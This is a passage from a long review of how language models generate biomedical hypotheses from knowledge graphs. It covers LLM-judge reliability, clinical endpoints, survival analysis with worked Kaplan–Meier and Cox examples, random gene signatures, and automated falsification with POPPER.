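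The cap is defensible, because a confident claim about a connection nobody has studied is out of proportion to the evidence. But it means the criterion partly measures whether the model received a path. Okonkwo and colleagues reply that experts supplied the criteria before the condition with two names existed. However, their appendix describes those experts scoring hypotheses from all four conditions.

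The average also hides large differences between models. The table compares the pick-one-step prompt with the two names.

| Model | Evidence proportionality, two names | Evidence proportionality, full path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.98 | 3.41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.60 | 3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| BioMistral-7B | 2.09 | 1.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.81 | 2.60 |

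GPT-4o accounts for more than half of the average gain, which falls from 0.23 to 0.12 without it. GPT-4o was the main judge for the other five models, but Qwen3-235B judged GPT-4o's hypotheses so that GPT-4o wouldn't score its own. GPT-4o's large gain may therefore partly reflect the different judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored everything as a second judge and agreed with the main judges least on this criterion (correlation 0.67, against 0.84 for testability).

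Three human experts saw a much bigger difference when they scored the hypotheses for 55 paths on evidence proportionality, without knowing the conditions. Their average scores were 3.48 and 3.18 with the full path, 2.11 with only the two names, and 1.00 with only the enzyme. For 50 of the 55 paths, all three said the hypothesis written from the two names made speculative leaps.

This is the study's strongest result, though the blinding was probably imperfect. One full-path prompt made the model explain why it preferred its chosen step to its neighbours, and the other made it begin with a section headed "Rationale", so an expert could have recognised hypotheses from either. Judging whether a claim fits the writer's evidence also requires knowing what that evidence was. If the experts compared every hypothesis with the path, those written without it would have looked unsupported even if they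 were good biology. The result is convincing evidence that models shown a path stay close to it, but weaker evidence that staying close makes a hypothesis more likely to be true.

### Shuffling the middle steps

To test whether the order of the steps mattered, Okonkwo and colleagues shuffled the nodes between the two end nodes in the 518 paths long enough to shuffle. With the pick-one-step prompt, average evidence proportionality across the five models other than GPT-4o fell by 0.79, from 2.81 to 2.01. Since the end nodes stayed the same, the fall must have come from the middle of the path.

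The drop in score was largest for Qwen3-235B (1.11) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.94). The smallest model, BioMistral-7B, lost only 0.20, and its score hardly changed with the other full-path prompt, so it seems to have made little use of the path.

The fall in scores is harder to interpret because the rubric gives a 1 to any model that ignores the path, even if it does so because the scrambled path makes no sense. A model that followed the scrambled path would also write a poor hypothesis. The test shows that the contents of the path affect the hypothesis, but not whether a model would detect a bad path.

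Scrambled paths also scored lower than no path at all (2.01 against 2.58). *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On its biomedical task, a model scored 57.8 out of 100 with the graph, 57.1 without it and 52.7 with a shuffled graph. On a task from the book site GoodReads, the scores were 76.6 with the graph and 9.8 without it. The model apparently already knew most of the information in the biomedical graph, so a correct graph added little and a wrong one could still lower the score.

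This matters because many real paths are weak. Three experts reviewed all 550 paths in HypoKG and judged none invalid, but found only about 40% directly supported at every step. The others ran through hubs, such as the entry for congenital lactase deficiency. Okonkwo and colleagues kept these paths on purpose to see whether models would reason carefully from uncertain evidence. A hypothesis can therefore be in proportion to its path even when the path is poor evidence.

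Longer paths helped less. Okonkwo and colleagues count the crossings in each path, which are steps between different kinds of entity, such as from a metabolic pathway to a disease. Four crossings was the only length at which the full path had a higher total score than the two names (17.81 against 16.53). On long paths, models tended to focus on one strong step and neglect the enzyme or the disease. The results for the longest paths are uncertain, because at eight crossings all the averages are exact thirds, which suggests that they come from only one or two paths.

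Nobody checked whether any of the 13,200 hypotheses was true. The models are also no longer the newest; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. Most of the stronger models in the study made more use of the path, so newer ones may too. But newer models may also already know more biochemistry, in which case the path would add less.

### When the model has to search

HypoKG handed each model a finished path. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough*, in which a free-form agent did worse than a plain search program, shows what can happen when a model explores the graph itself. The task begins with a list, for example of 13 drugs. The system has to find a logical query, such as "drugs that interact with both drug 1 and drug 2", that returns exactly the drugs on the list. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

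Jaccard = items in both the answer and the list / items in either

A query that returned 20 drugs, 10 of them on the list, would score 10/23, or 0.43.

| Method | BioKG | PharmKG8k |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with graph tools | 0.224 | 0.216 |
| Symbolic search | 0.420 | 0.495 |
| Small generator trained on the graph | 0.718 | 0.633 |
| HypoAgent | 0.885 | 0.826 |

HypoAgent, the system the paper proposes, divides the work between the small generator and a language model. The generator writes a query, and a program runs it and checks which parts recover drugs on the list. The language model reads these results and decides what to change, and the generator then writes a new query. In one case with 13 drugs, the first query scored 0.23. The language model found a promising drug to build the next query around, but the query it wrote itself scored only 0.08. When it passed the drug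 to the generator instead, the new query matched the list perfectly.

These scores measure fit to the graph. The researchers made each list by running a query on the graph, so a perfect answer always existed, whereas a list of symptoms in a clinic may not have one. The answer "drugs that interact with both drug 1 and drug 2" also describes the list without explaining anything about a disease.

### Predicting diabetes research

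A better test is whether access to a graph brings a hypothesis closer to what researchers later find. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 177 relations involving diabetes that first appeared in 2024. GPT-4o-mini received two entities and chose the relation between them from PubTator 3's types, with access only to knowledge from before 2024. In the table, "Matched" is the share of answers that agreed with the later finding, and "New" is the share that the older database didn't already contain.

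| What the model used | Matched | New |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 36.7% | 94.4% |
| Triples | 32.2% | 97.2% |
| Articles | 43.4% | 93.2% |
| Agent with all sources (best setting) | 38.4% | 100% |
| Agent with the graph only | 28.8% | 98.9% |

Answers given with the triples were slightly more novel and slightly less accurate than those from memory. A wrong answer also counts as novel if nobody has recorded it, so a novelty score of 100% doesn't show that the answers are correct. The difference in accuracy between memory and triples is eight questions out of 177, which is too small to show that triples do harm. There is no sign that triples help either, but articles probably do.

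The agent's 38.4% is its best result across four thresholds for accepting its own hypothesis. At the other three it matched 31% to 34%, less than the model did from memory. In another version, separate agents wrote and criticised the hypotheses. As Yang and colleagues raised the score needed for acceptance from 30 to 90 out of 100, the share of answers that matched what researchers later reported fell from 26.0% to 17.5%. They observe that the critic's comments were often generic, which may explain the drop.

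### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of HypoKG's scores come from LLM judges, so the judges' reliability affects how much the novelty gap means. The largest comparison with scientists is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 models wrote hypotheses for problems taken from recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The preprints' authors rated the hypotheses, giving 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

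No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors'. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second judge in HypoKG, gave the models' hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' 4.36. Every hypothesis in HypoKG came from a model, so this bias wouldn't directly favour one condition. But a judge that scores unfamiliar claims as original could well give the invented detour from CDO1 to oxalate a higher rating.

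Human reviewers sometimes also prefer ideas written by models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 natural language processing researchers reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, and judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human experts. But in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), LLM judges preferred research questions written by models, while experts found those questions narrow or too closely tied to their sources.

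A newer model doesn't automatically fix this. The research institute Ai2 tested six LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of machine-learning ideas. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that changing a few words of the prompt shifted one judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Letting the judges search the literature didn't reliably help.

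The best evidence for LLM judges comes from *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts and several models scored 72 ideas from 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other's at 0.57. The model agreed less with the experts on soundness, the criterion on which the experts also agreed with each other least. Soundness is probably the study's closest criterion to evidence proportionality, so both human and LLM judges may be least reliable on the score that matters most for grounding.

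### What ratings of interest can show

Researchers can also have scientists judge the ideas instead of an LLM. Gu and Krenn (2024) did this on a large scale with their system SciMuse in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026.

SciMuse's graph is simpler than Hetionet or PrimeKG. It has 123,128 scientific concepts and links two of them if they appear together in the title or abstract of a paper. The links come from more than 58 million papers across all fields. Because they record only co-occurrence, they have no types such as "inhibits" and describe no mechanism.

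GPT-4 proposed joint projects for pairs of researchers, based on the titles of their recent papers. For a third of the ideas, it also received a pair of concepts that another program had predicted would lead to highly cited work. For another third, it received a random pair from the graph, and for the rest, no concepts. Then 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, nearly all in the natural sciences, rated 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

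The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, though the leaders gave 24.9% of the ideas a 4 or 5. The graph didn't make the ideas more interesting. Ideas from the highly cited pairs, which should have had the most impact, averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for those from random pairs and 2.41 for those written without the graph.

Gu and Krenn also gave PhD students the same task for six of the group leaders, all in physics-related fields, with ten minutes per idea. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and the much newer GPT-5.2's 2.58, differences too small to be meaningful. The comparison favoured the models because they could draw on everything they had learned in training, while the students had no internet access.

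Gu and Krenn interpret a high interest rating to mean that an idea deserves further thought, which doesn't imply that it is feasible, important or true. The leaders also preferred collaborations close to their own field, so a rating may partly reflect familiarity. Bao and colleagues similarly found that scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated more probable and less novel. Ratings like these are useful for judging whether scientists would bother to read the output, but they don't measure whether a graph makes it more accurate.

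The graph was useful for ranking ideas, however. Group leaders were less interested in ideas built on highly connected concepts. A small neural network given only features of the graph ranked an idea rated 4 or 5 above one with a lower rating 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Does grounding cost novelty?

One argument that grounding limits novelty is that a model that keeps strictly to a graph can only rearrange known relations. Graphs work well for answering questions because they contain the answers. After 30,841 trials, *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) concludes that what matters about the retrieved part of a graph is whether it contains the answer. A graph never contains the answer when the task is to propose a new hypothesis. HypoKG's novelty scores fit this argument, as does Bao and colleagues' survey, in which scientists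 preferred probable ideas to novel ones.

The opposing argument is that a graph can supply the novelty. In HypoKG, models given only the names of an enzyme and a disease received the highest novelty scores, but the pair came from the graph, and almost no paper mentions the two together. When the models chose the disease themselves, they picked Alzheimer's and diabetes. A graph also records what is known, which helps a system avoid repeating it. This is probably why triples raised the share of new answers in BioVerge. BioDisco's novelty scores also rose when its developers added the graph and papers.

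*The Alien Space of Science* (Rahaman, 2026) scores plausibility and novelty separately. One model scores whether a combination of ideas makes sense given the literature, and another scores how likely any existing group of researchers is to propose it. The system then looks for combinations that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. Using only machine-learning papers from before 2025, it selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, and these included combinations from 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. The best rate for strictly novel combinations was 3.24 times chance, so they were much harder to predict but still possible to predict better than chance, at least in machine learning.

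Neither approach solves the problem that both graphs and models often leave out null effects. Bao and colleagues found that in 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed that something has no effect, none of the models did. PubTator 3 has no relation for "no effect", so its graph would do little to lead a model to propose one.

The opposing arguments are easier to reconcile if grounding applies separately to each link in a hypothesis. Okonkwo and colleagues wrote a hypothesis about CDO1 to illustrate a perfect score of 25. It treats the role of AGXT as established and proposes that losing CDO1 as well may make the disease worse, perhaps because the two enzymes' pathways compete for a form of vitamin B6. It predicts that liver cells lacking both enzymes will make more oxalate than cells lacking only AGXT, and that extra vitamin B6 will partly reverse this. A reader can see which link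 is known and which is a guess, and an experiment could prove the guess wrong.

The hypothesis gets full marks for testability with an outcome measured in cells in a dish. HypoKG's criterion requires an intervention, a model system and a measurable result, so a hypothesis can meet it without naming anything a doctor could measure in a patient.

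## Tying a hypothesis to a clinical endpoint

The CDO1 hypothesis predicts how much oxalate liver cells will make in a dish. To test it in people with primary hyperoxaluria, a doctor would have to choose what to measure. Oxalate in the urine is the easy choice, but patients care about kidney stones and kidney failure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep a joint glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). It defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. Urinary oxalate reflects none of these directly, so it is a biomarker. An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse statistically to answer a particular question, and its definition normally covers what they measure, when, and with what tool. "Kidney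 function" is too vague to be an endpoint, but "months from enrolment to the start of dialysis" is specific enough.

A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker used in place of a clinical outcome because researchers expect it to predict that outcome. By this definition, even the fish-oil trial used a surrogate. It measured a physiological response, the number of minutes before blood flow stopped in a cooled finger. A diary of patients' attacks over a winter would have been a closer measure of what they go through.

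### Kinds of endpoint

Cancer research has the most developed set of endpoints. The table draws on the FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) and *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), which is still a draft.

| Endpoint | What researchers measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | Time from randomisation to death from any cause | Objective and exact | Needs long follow-up, and later treatments can blur the result |
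| Progression-free survival | Time from randomisation until the cancer grows or spreads, or the patient dies | Gives results sooner and with fewer patients | Depends on when scans take place and who reads them |
| Objective response rate | Share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount | The drug, not the natural course of the disease, explains the shrinkage | Does not always go with longer survival |
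| Symptom scores | Patients' own ratings, for example of pain | Reflects how patients feel | Open to bias if patients know which treatment they received |

Oncologists judge other endpoints against overall survival, which also reflects the harm a treatment does. The FDA describes drugs that acted against tumours but were so toxic that patients on them died sooner.

In the 1970s the FDA usually approved cancer drugs because they shrank tumours. In the early 1980s it began to require more direct evidence of benefit, such as longer survival or relief of symptoms. As later drugs shrank tumours more and delayed their growth for longer, the agency again accepted these measures in some settings. Today a high tumour response rate can support full approval or only accelerated approval, depending on the disease and the size of the effect. After accelerated approval, the manufacturer must then confirm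 the benefit, and the agency may withdraw the drug if the benefit doesn't appear.

The FDA accepts a surrogate for accelerated approval if it is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For full approval, trials must already have shown that a change in the surrogate predicts a change in the outcome, as they have for blood pressure.

### The drugs that stopped extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. When hospitals introduced continuous heart monitoring in the late 1960s, doctors saw these beats as possible precursors of a fatal rhythm and began to suppress them. They did this for two decades without empirical evidence that it helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*. Their reasoning would make a tidy path in a knowledge graph:

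flecainide – suppresses – extra heartbeats – precede – fatal arrhythmia

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing patients' extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. The investigators randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats a drug had already been shown to suppress, so the drugs had succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison began. They gave 755 patients flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 (3.5%) on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

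The investigators stopped both drugs early and could not explain the extra deaths. A knowledge graph built in 1985 would probably have contained every link in the path, and a hypothesis that a model wrote from it would have scored well on evidence proportionality.

CAST also shows why it matters which patients a trial enrolls. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in many kinds of heart disease, although everyone in the trial had recently had a heart attack. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether the episode shows that statistical evidence should outrank mechanistic reasoning. Howick argues that it does. Holman, whose objection *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses, replies that drug companies' money distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle the matter. The trial does at least show that a drug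 can change a surrogate endpoint as its mechanism predicts and still kill patients.

### Who does worse and who benefits

In hypotheses about biomarkers, people often use the word "predicts" for two different claims. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a biomarker prognostic if it indicates how likely a patient is to have an event such as a relapse. It calls a biomarker predictive if people who have it are more likely than similar people without it to be helped or harmed by a treatment.

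Suppose a laboratory measures an invented marker, B, in bladder tumours. The table shows the percentage of patients alive after three years in two hypothetical scenarios.

| Patients | B is prognostic: no chemotherapy | B is prognostic: chemotherapy | B is predictive: no chemotherapy | B is predictive: chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low B | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| High B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

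Measuring B helps a doctor choose a treatment only if B is predictive. In that case, patients with high B get the side effects of chemotherapy without the benefit, and the doctor should offer them something else. If B is only prognostic, chemotherapy saves ten patients in every hundred whatever their level of B.

But the patients who received chemotherapy look the same in both worlds: 60% of the low group and 40% of the high group are alive. A researcher whose cohort contains only treated patients can't tell which world it comes from. This is a problem for the ADRM1 hypothesis, in which high activity of the gene predicts a poorer response to chemotherapy and reduced survival. Shorter survival among treated patients would fit either kind of marker. Tumour response is better evidence here, since tumours rarely shrink on their own, but the most convincing test compares patients who had the treatment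 with patients who did not.

A prognostic marker can still be useful if it separates high-risk from low-risk patients widely enough. If a treatment prevents a fifth of deaths at every level of risk, it saves ten in a hundred patients who have a 50% risk of dying, but only one in a hundred who have a 5% risk. Saving that one patient might not justify the toxicity for the other 99. A marker is useful in this way when a treatment already exists and doctors need to decide who can safely skip it.

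### From patient records to a hazard ratio

A new trial takes years, so researchers usually test a hypothesis first on a retrospective cohort, a group of patients whose data and outcomes have already been recorded. Building such a cohort from hospital records takes many small decisions, such as which table holds the date of death. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) describes agents that make these decisions at the Mayo Clinic and keep them consistent from one step to the next, while investigators review the cohorts and endpoint analyses.

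Take an invented cohort of ten people with bladder cancer. The clock starts at diagnosis, because nobody randomised them.

| Group | Month of death | Month last seen alive |
|---|---|---|
| High B | 3, 6, 9, 14 | 20 |
| Low B | 12, 18 | 8, 24, 24 |

One patient with low B moved away after month 8. Statisticians call such a patient censored. Dropping the patient would waste eight months of information, and counting the patient as alive at month 24 would be a guess.

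A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids both. At each death, the researcher multiplies the curve's current value by the share of patients under observation who are still alive. In the low group, four patients remained at month 12 and three survived, so the curve drops to 3/4, or 75%. At month 18, two of three survived, so it drops to 75% × 2/3, or 50%. In the high group, the curve ends at 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 20%. The method assumes that censored patients had the same prospects as those who stayed. If the sickest patients tend to leave for a hospice elsewhere, the curve will overestimate survival.

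The log-rank test measures how surprising this gap would be if B made no difference. Each death would then be equally likely to be that of any patient still under observation.

| Month of death | High B under observation | Low B under observation | Expected deaths in high group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
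| 18 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

The high group had 4 deaths, compared with about 2.4 expected. The test squares the difference and divides it by its variance, here 1.39, which gives 1.94 and a p-value of about 0.16. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

The Cox model measures the size of the effect:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here h is the hazard, the rate at which patients still alive at time t are dying, and x is 1 for high B and 0 for low B. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the low group's hazard, which can change over time in any way. Dividing the high group's hazard by the low group's cancels h₀(t) and leaves exp(β), the hazard ratio. The computer finds the β that makes the observed order of deaths most likely. For these ten patients β is 1.16, so the hazard ratio is exp(1.16), or about 3.2.

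At any moment, patients with high B were dying at about 3.2 times the rate of the others. This doesn't mean that they died 3.2 times sooner or that 3.2 times as many died. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 18, so the data are also consistent with B having no effect or even being mildly protective. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern, the p-value would fall below 0.0001, but the hazard ratio would stay about the same.

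The Cox model also assumes that the hazard ratio is constant over time. If an operation kills some patients in the first month and protects the rest for years, the two survival curves cross, and a single ratio describes neither period. For overall survival, the FDA generally recommends reporting a Kaplan–Meier plot, a log-rank test and a Cox hazard ratio with its confidence interval.

### Treatments, cut-offs and repeated tests

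In a retrospective cohort, doctors chose each patient's treatment, often based on characteristics such as age. Suppose that marker B has no effect on the disease but rises with age, and that doctors give chemotherapy to 80 of 100 patients with low B but only 20 of 100 with high B. If 60% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients are alive after three years, then 54% of the low-B group survive, compared with 36% of the high-B group. B would look dangerous on a plot of the two survival curves, even though the difference comes from the treatment.

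The usual remedy is to add the treatment to the model as a second variable z:

h(t|x,z) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x + β₂z + β₃xz)

With z in the model, β₁ no longer includes the effect of the chemotherapy. The last term tests whether the marker is predictive, because β₃ differs from zero only if the treatment's relative effect differs between patients with high and low B. Adding z corrects only for recorded factors, so if doctors withheld chemotherapy from patients who looked frail, and no record mentions frailty, the bias remains. Randomised trials can have a similar problem, because many let patients on the control treatment switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, and the FDA warns that this can confound the comparison of survival.

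The choice of cut-off can also produce misleading results. Biology rarely divides patients into "high" and "low" groups, so the researcher has to choose where to split them. Ten patients with different levels of B can be split in nine places, and trying all nine and reporting the best makes a low p-value much more likely, even for a useless marker. The ADRM1 rewrite left this choice open. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the cut-off in advance or by using the measured level itself in the Cox model. The FDA treats a survival analysis as exploratory if it was not planned before anyone saw the results.

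Testing many hypotheses has the same effect. If 20 markers have no effect and a researcher tests each one independently at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. A language model can write 20 hypotheses in a few minutes, and if someone publishes only the one that worked, readers can't know about the other 19. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the chance of any false positive falls back to about 5%, though real effects become harder to detect. Genetic studies, which test thousands of genes, often use a gentler correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Neither correction works if nobody counts the tests that failed.

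### Random genes that predict survival

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that a typical gene is related to survival in breast cancer, contrary to what all these precautions assume.

Hundreds of cancer studies have followed the same plan. Researchers studied a mechanism in cells or animals, derived a "signature" of genes whose activity changed with it, and showed that the signature separated patients who lived longer from those who died sooner. They took this as evidence that the mechanism mattered in people. Venet and colleagues applied the last step to three signatures unrelated to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, where on the body skin cells came from, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with overall survival in a cohort of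 295 patients from the Netherlands.

They then tested 1,890 published gene sets from all fields of biomedicine and found that 67% were associated with survival at p < 0.05. For random gene sets of the same sizes, the figure was 77%. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than random sets of the same size, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. At the same threshold, 26% of single genes were associated with survival.

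Cell division explains this, because tumours that grow quickly kill sooner and growth changes the activity of a large part of the genome. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the genes most closely correlated with PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, across 36 healthy tissues. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index. When they adjusted for it, the published and the random signatures lost almost all of their association with survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not help, because so many other genes also correlate with cell division.

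Correcting for multiple tests would not have exposed the problem, because these associations are real. Even after such a correction, 17% of genes remained linked to survival. But a gene's association with survival does not show that a proposed mechanism involving that gene drives the disease. If a language model wrote a mechanism for a randomly chosen gene, a breast cancer cohort would appear to confirm it about a quarter of the time.

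Venet and colleagues recommend testing whether a signature does better than random ones. Critics thought they had overstated the problem. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three joke signatures had modest hazard ratios (2.4, 1.9 and 1.8), could count as associated with outcome in either direction, and were tested in only one cohort. The last objection is only partly fair, since Venet and colleagues repeated their main analyses in a second cohort and with relapse as the endpoint. In those repeat analyses, 45% to 56% of the published gene sets were still associated with the outcome. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports that published cancer signatures do beat most random ones in the kind of comparison Venet and colleagues proposed.

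Some researchers have adopted the test. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compares its gene signature with 1,000 random ones of the same size. The signature outperformed them, with p-values of 0.038 in breast cancer, 0.035 in colon cancer and 0.001 in lung cancer. The first two are close to the usual 0.05 limit, but they are more meaningful than a much smaller p-value from a test against no association.

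### Letting agents try to refute a hypothesis

Such checks would take far too long to do by hand for every hypothesis a model writes. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automate them with a system named POPPER, described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. The system takes a hypothesis in plain language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signal between immune cells). One agent proposes a measurement that should show no effect if the hypothesis is false. A second agent writes code to run the test on existing databases and returns a p-value.

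The first agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns, so it can't choose tests based on how good their results will look. Another model discards tests that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis.

POPPER runs several tests and may stop at any point, which would make ordinary p-values misleading. It therefore converts each one into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

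If the hypothesis is wrong, each e-value averages at most 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false positives. With α at 0.1, the threshold is 10. This limits false positives for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one euro and plays only fair games has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten euros, no matter how they bet or when they stop.

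| Round | Test for ZAP70 | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does its protein bind proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does its activity rise and fall with that pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change its activity also change the pathway's? | No result | – |
| 4 | Do rare variants in it go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

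The first row implies that κ is 0.5, so e is 0.5/√p. Round 2 gives an e of 0.5/√0.0088 ≈ 5.33, which brings the product to 0.5 × 5.33 ≈ 2.67. Round 4 gives about 23, which would bring the product to about 61. The published total is 30.78, about half that, so the program seems to have counted the failed third test as though it had found nothing, with an e of 0.5. The total is still well above the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

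Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positive rate by shuffling the data columns, which destroys any real relation between them. With a target rate of 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3% of false hypotheses on a benchmark of published findings from several fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% on two sets about immune genes. It accepted between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's older method, which assumes independent tests, accepted 17% to 31% of the false hypotheses when used to combine the same kind of p-values. On one of the immune sets, nine computational biologists performed about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

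These figures come from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the system accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on one immune set. The mathematical guarantee on the error rate holds only if every test is valid, and a weak model often writes invalid ones. The most common faults were misread p-values (36% of failures) and uninformative tests (28%). In another 17%, the test did not follow from the hypothesis.

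Tests on shuffled data don't detect that last fault very well. In round 2, for example, immune cells called T cells make both ZAP70 and interleukin-2, so the activity of the two would rise and fall together across tissues even if neither affected the other. Shuffling removes this correlation, so POPPER correctly finds nothing, but in real data the correlation remains, as the effect of cell division did in breast tumours, and a false hypothesis could pass. The relevance check is supposed to prevent this, but it approved 85% of proposed tests, while people using the same criteria approved 77%.

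The error rate also applies to one hypothesis at a time. If a model writes 1,000 false hypotheses, a limit of 0.1 lets through up to 100 of them. On the immune set, with 8.2% false positives and 58% power, acceptance multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about seven. That raises the probability of a plausible idea much more than that of a one-in-a-thousand guess. Producing interleukin-2 is not a clinical endpoint, so a hypothesis that passes still has to be tied to one.

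### A survival curve without patients

In *Contextual Invertible World Models*, Baker, Ren and colleagues (2026) appear to connect mechanism to survival. They trained a statistical model on 83 colorectal cancer cell lines to predict how well the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil kills each one. They then simulated gene editing by changing single genes in the input from mutated to normal, and had agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro interpret the changes.

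The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.268 with the real measurements, so they explained about 7% of the variation. Restoring KRAS to normal lowered predicted resistance by 0.0469, which the agents explained as a "KRAS Shield". Restoring PIK3CA raised it by 0.0085, which the agents attributed to a feedback loop between two signalling pathways and called the "PIK3CA Paradox". With predictions this weak, a change that small is more likely to be noise. Language models can nearly always suggest a mechanism for a result, and nothing here required the agents to consider whether the result was noise.

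In their introduction, Baker and colleagues write that they validated the framework "against human clinical data", with "flawless survival stratification" and a p-value below 0.0001. According to their methods section, however, they generated 200 artificial patients whose mutation rates matched those of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. They assigned each patient a survival time from a formula in which the hazard depended on having a normal APC gene and on MSI-High status, a sign of faulty DNA repair. They then split the patients at the median of the model's predicted sensitivity and compared survival in the two halves.

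The 200 patients in this cohort were simulated, and a formula generated their survival times from features that included MSI-High status and APC. The model also uses these two features to make its predictions, so the test could show only that a score and survival times built from the same features are related. The p-value reflects the formula and the number of simulated patients, and simulating 2,000 would have made it even smaller. The formula also gave KRAS no effect on survival, so even a perfect result couldn't have supported the paper's main claim that KRAS matters more than APC.

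Baker and colleagues call the cohort synthetic in their results and discussion, but they also write that it confirms the findings are "deeply conserved in human populations". Simulated patients can't confirm that, though they are useful for checking that code works or for estimating how many real patients a study needs. The atlas also holds survival times for real patients, and testing the findings on those could have shown them to be wrong.

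### Does a good mechanism predict success in trials?

Besides using survival in an old cohort, researchers can connect biology with patients by checking whether drugs with better-supported mechanisms succeeded more often over decades of drug development. Only about 10% of the programmes that enter clinical trials end in an approved drug, so the record includes many failures to learn from.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, collected 29,476 pairs of a drug's target gene and the disease that the drug was meant to treat. A pair had genetic support if studies of human DNA had linked the same gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of the pairs. They then calculated

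relative success = share of supported programmes that succeed / share of unsupported programmes that succeed

Supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from phase one trials to the market. For example, if 10 in 100 unsupported programmes produced a drug, 26 in 100 supported ones would.

The advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, where trials first have to show that a drug improves patients' outcomes. It was also larger where geneticists were more certain which gene was responsible. Relative success was 3.7 for inherited diseases caused by a single gene, and for common diseases it rose with that certainty. The size of the genetic effect made almost no difference.

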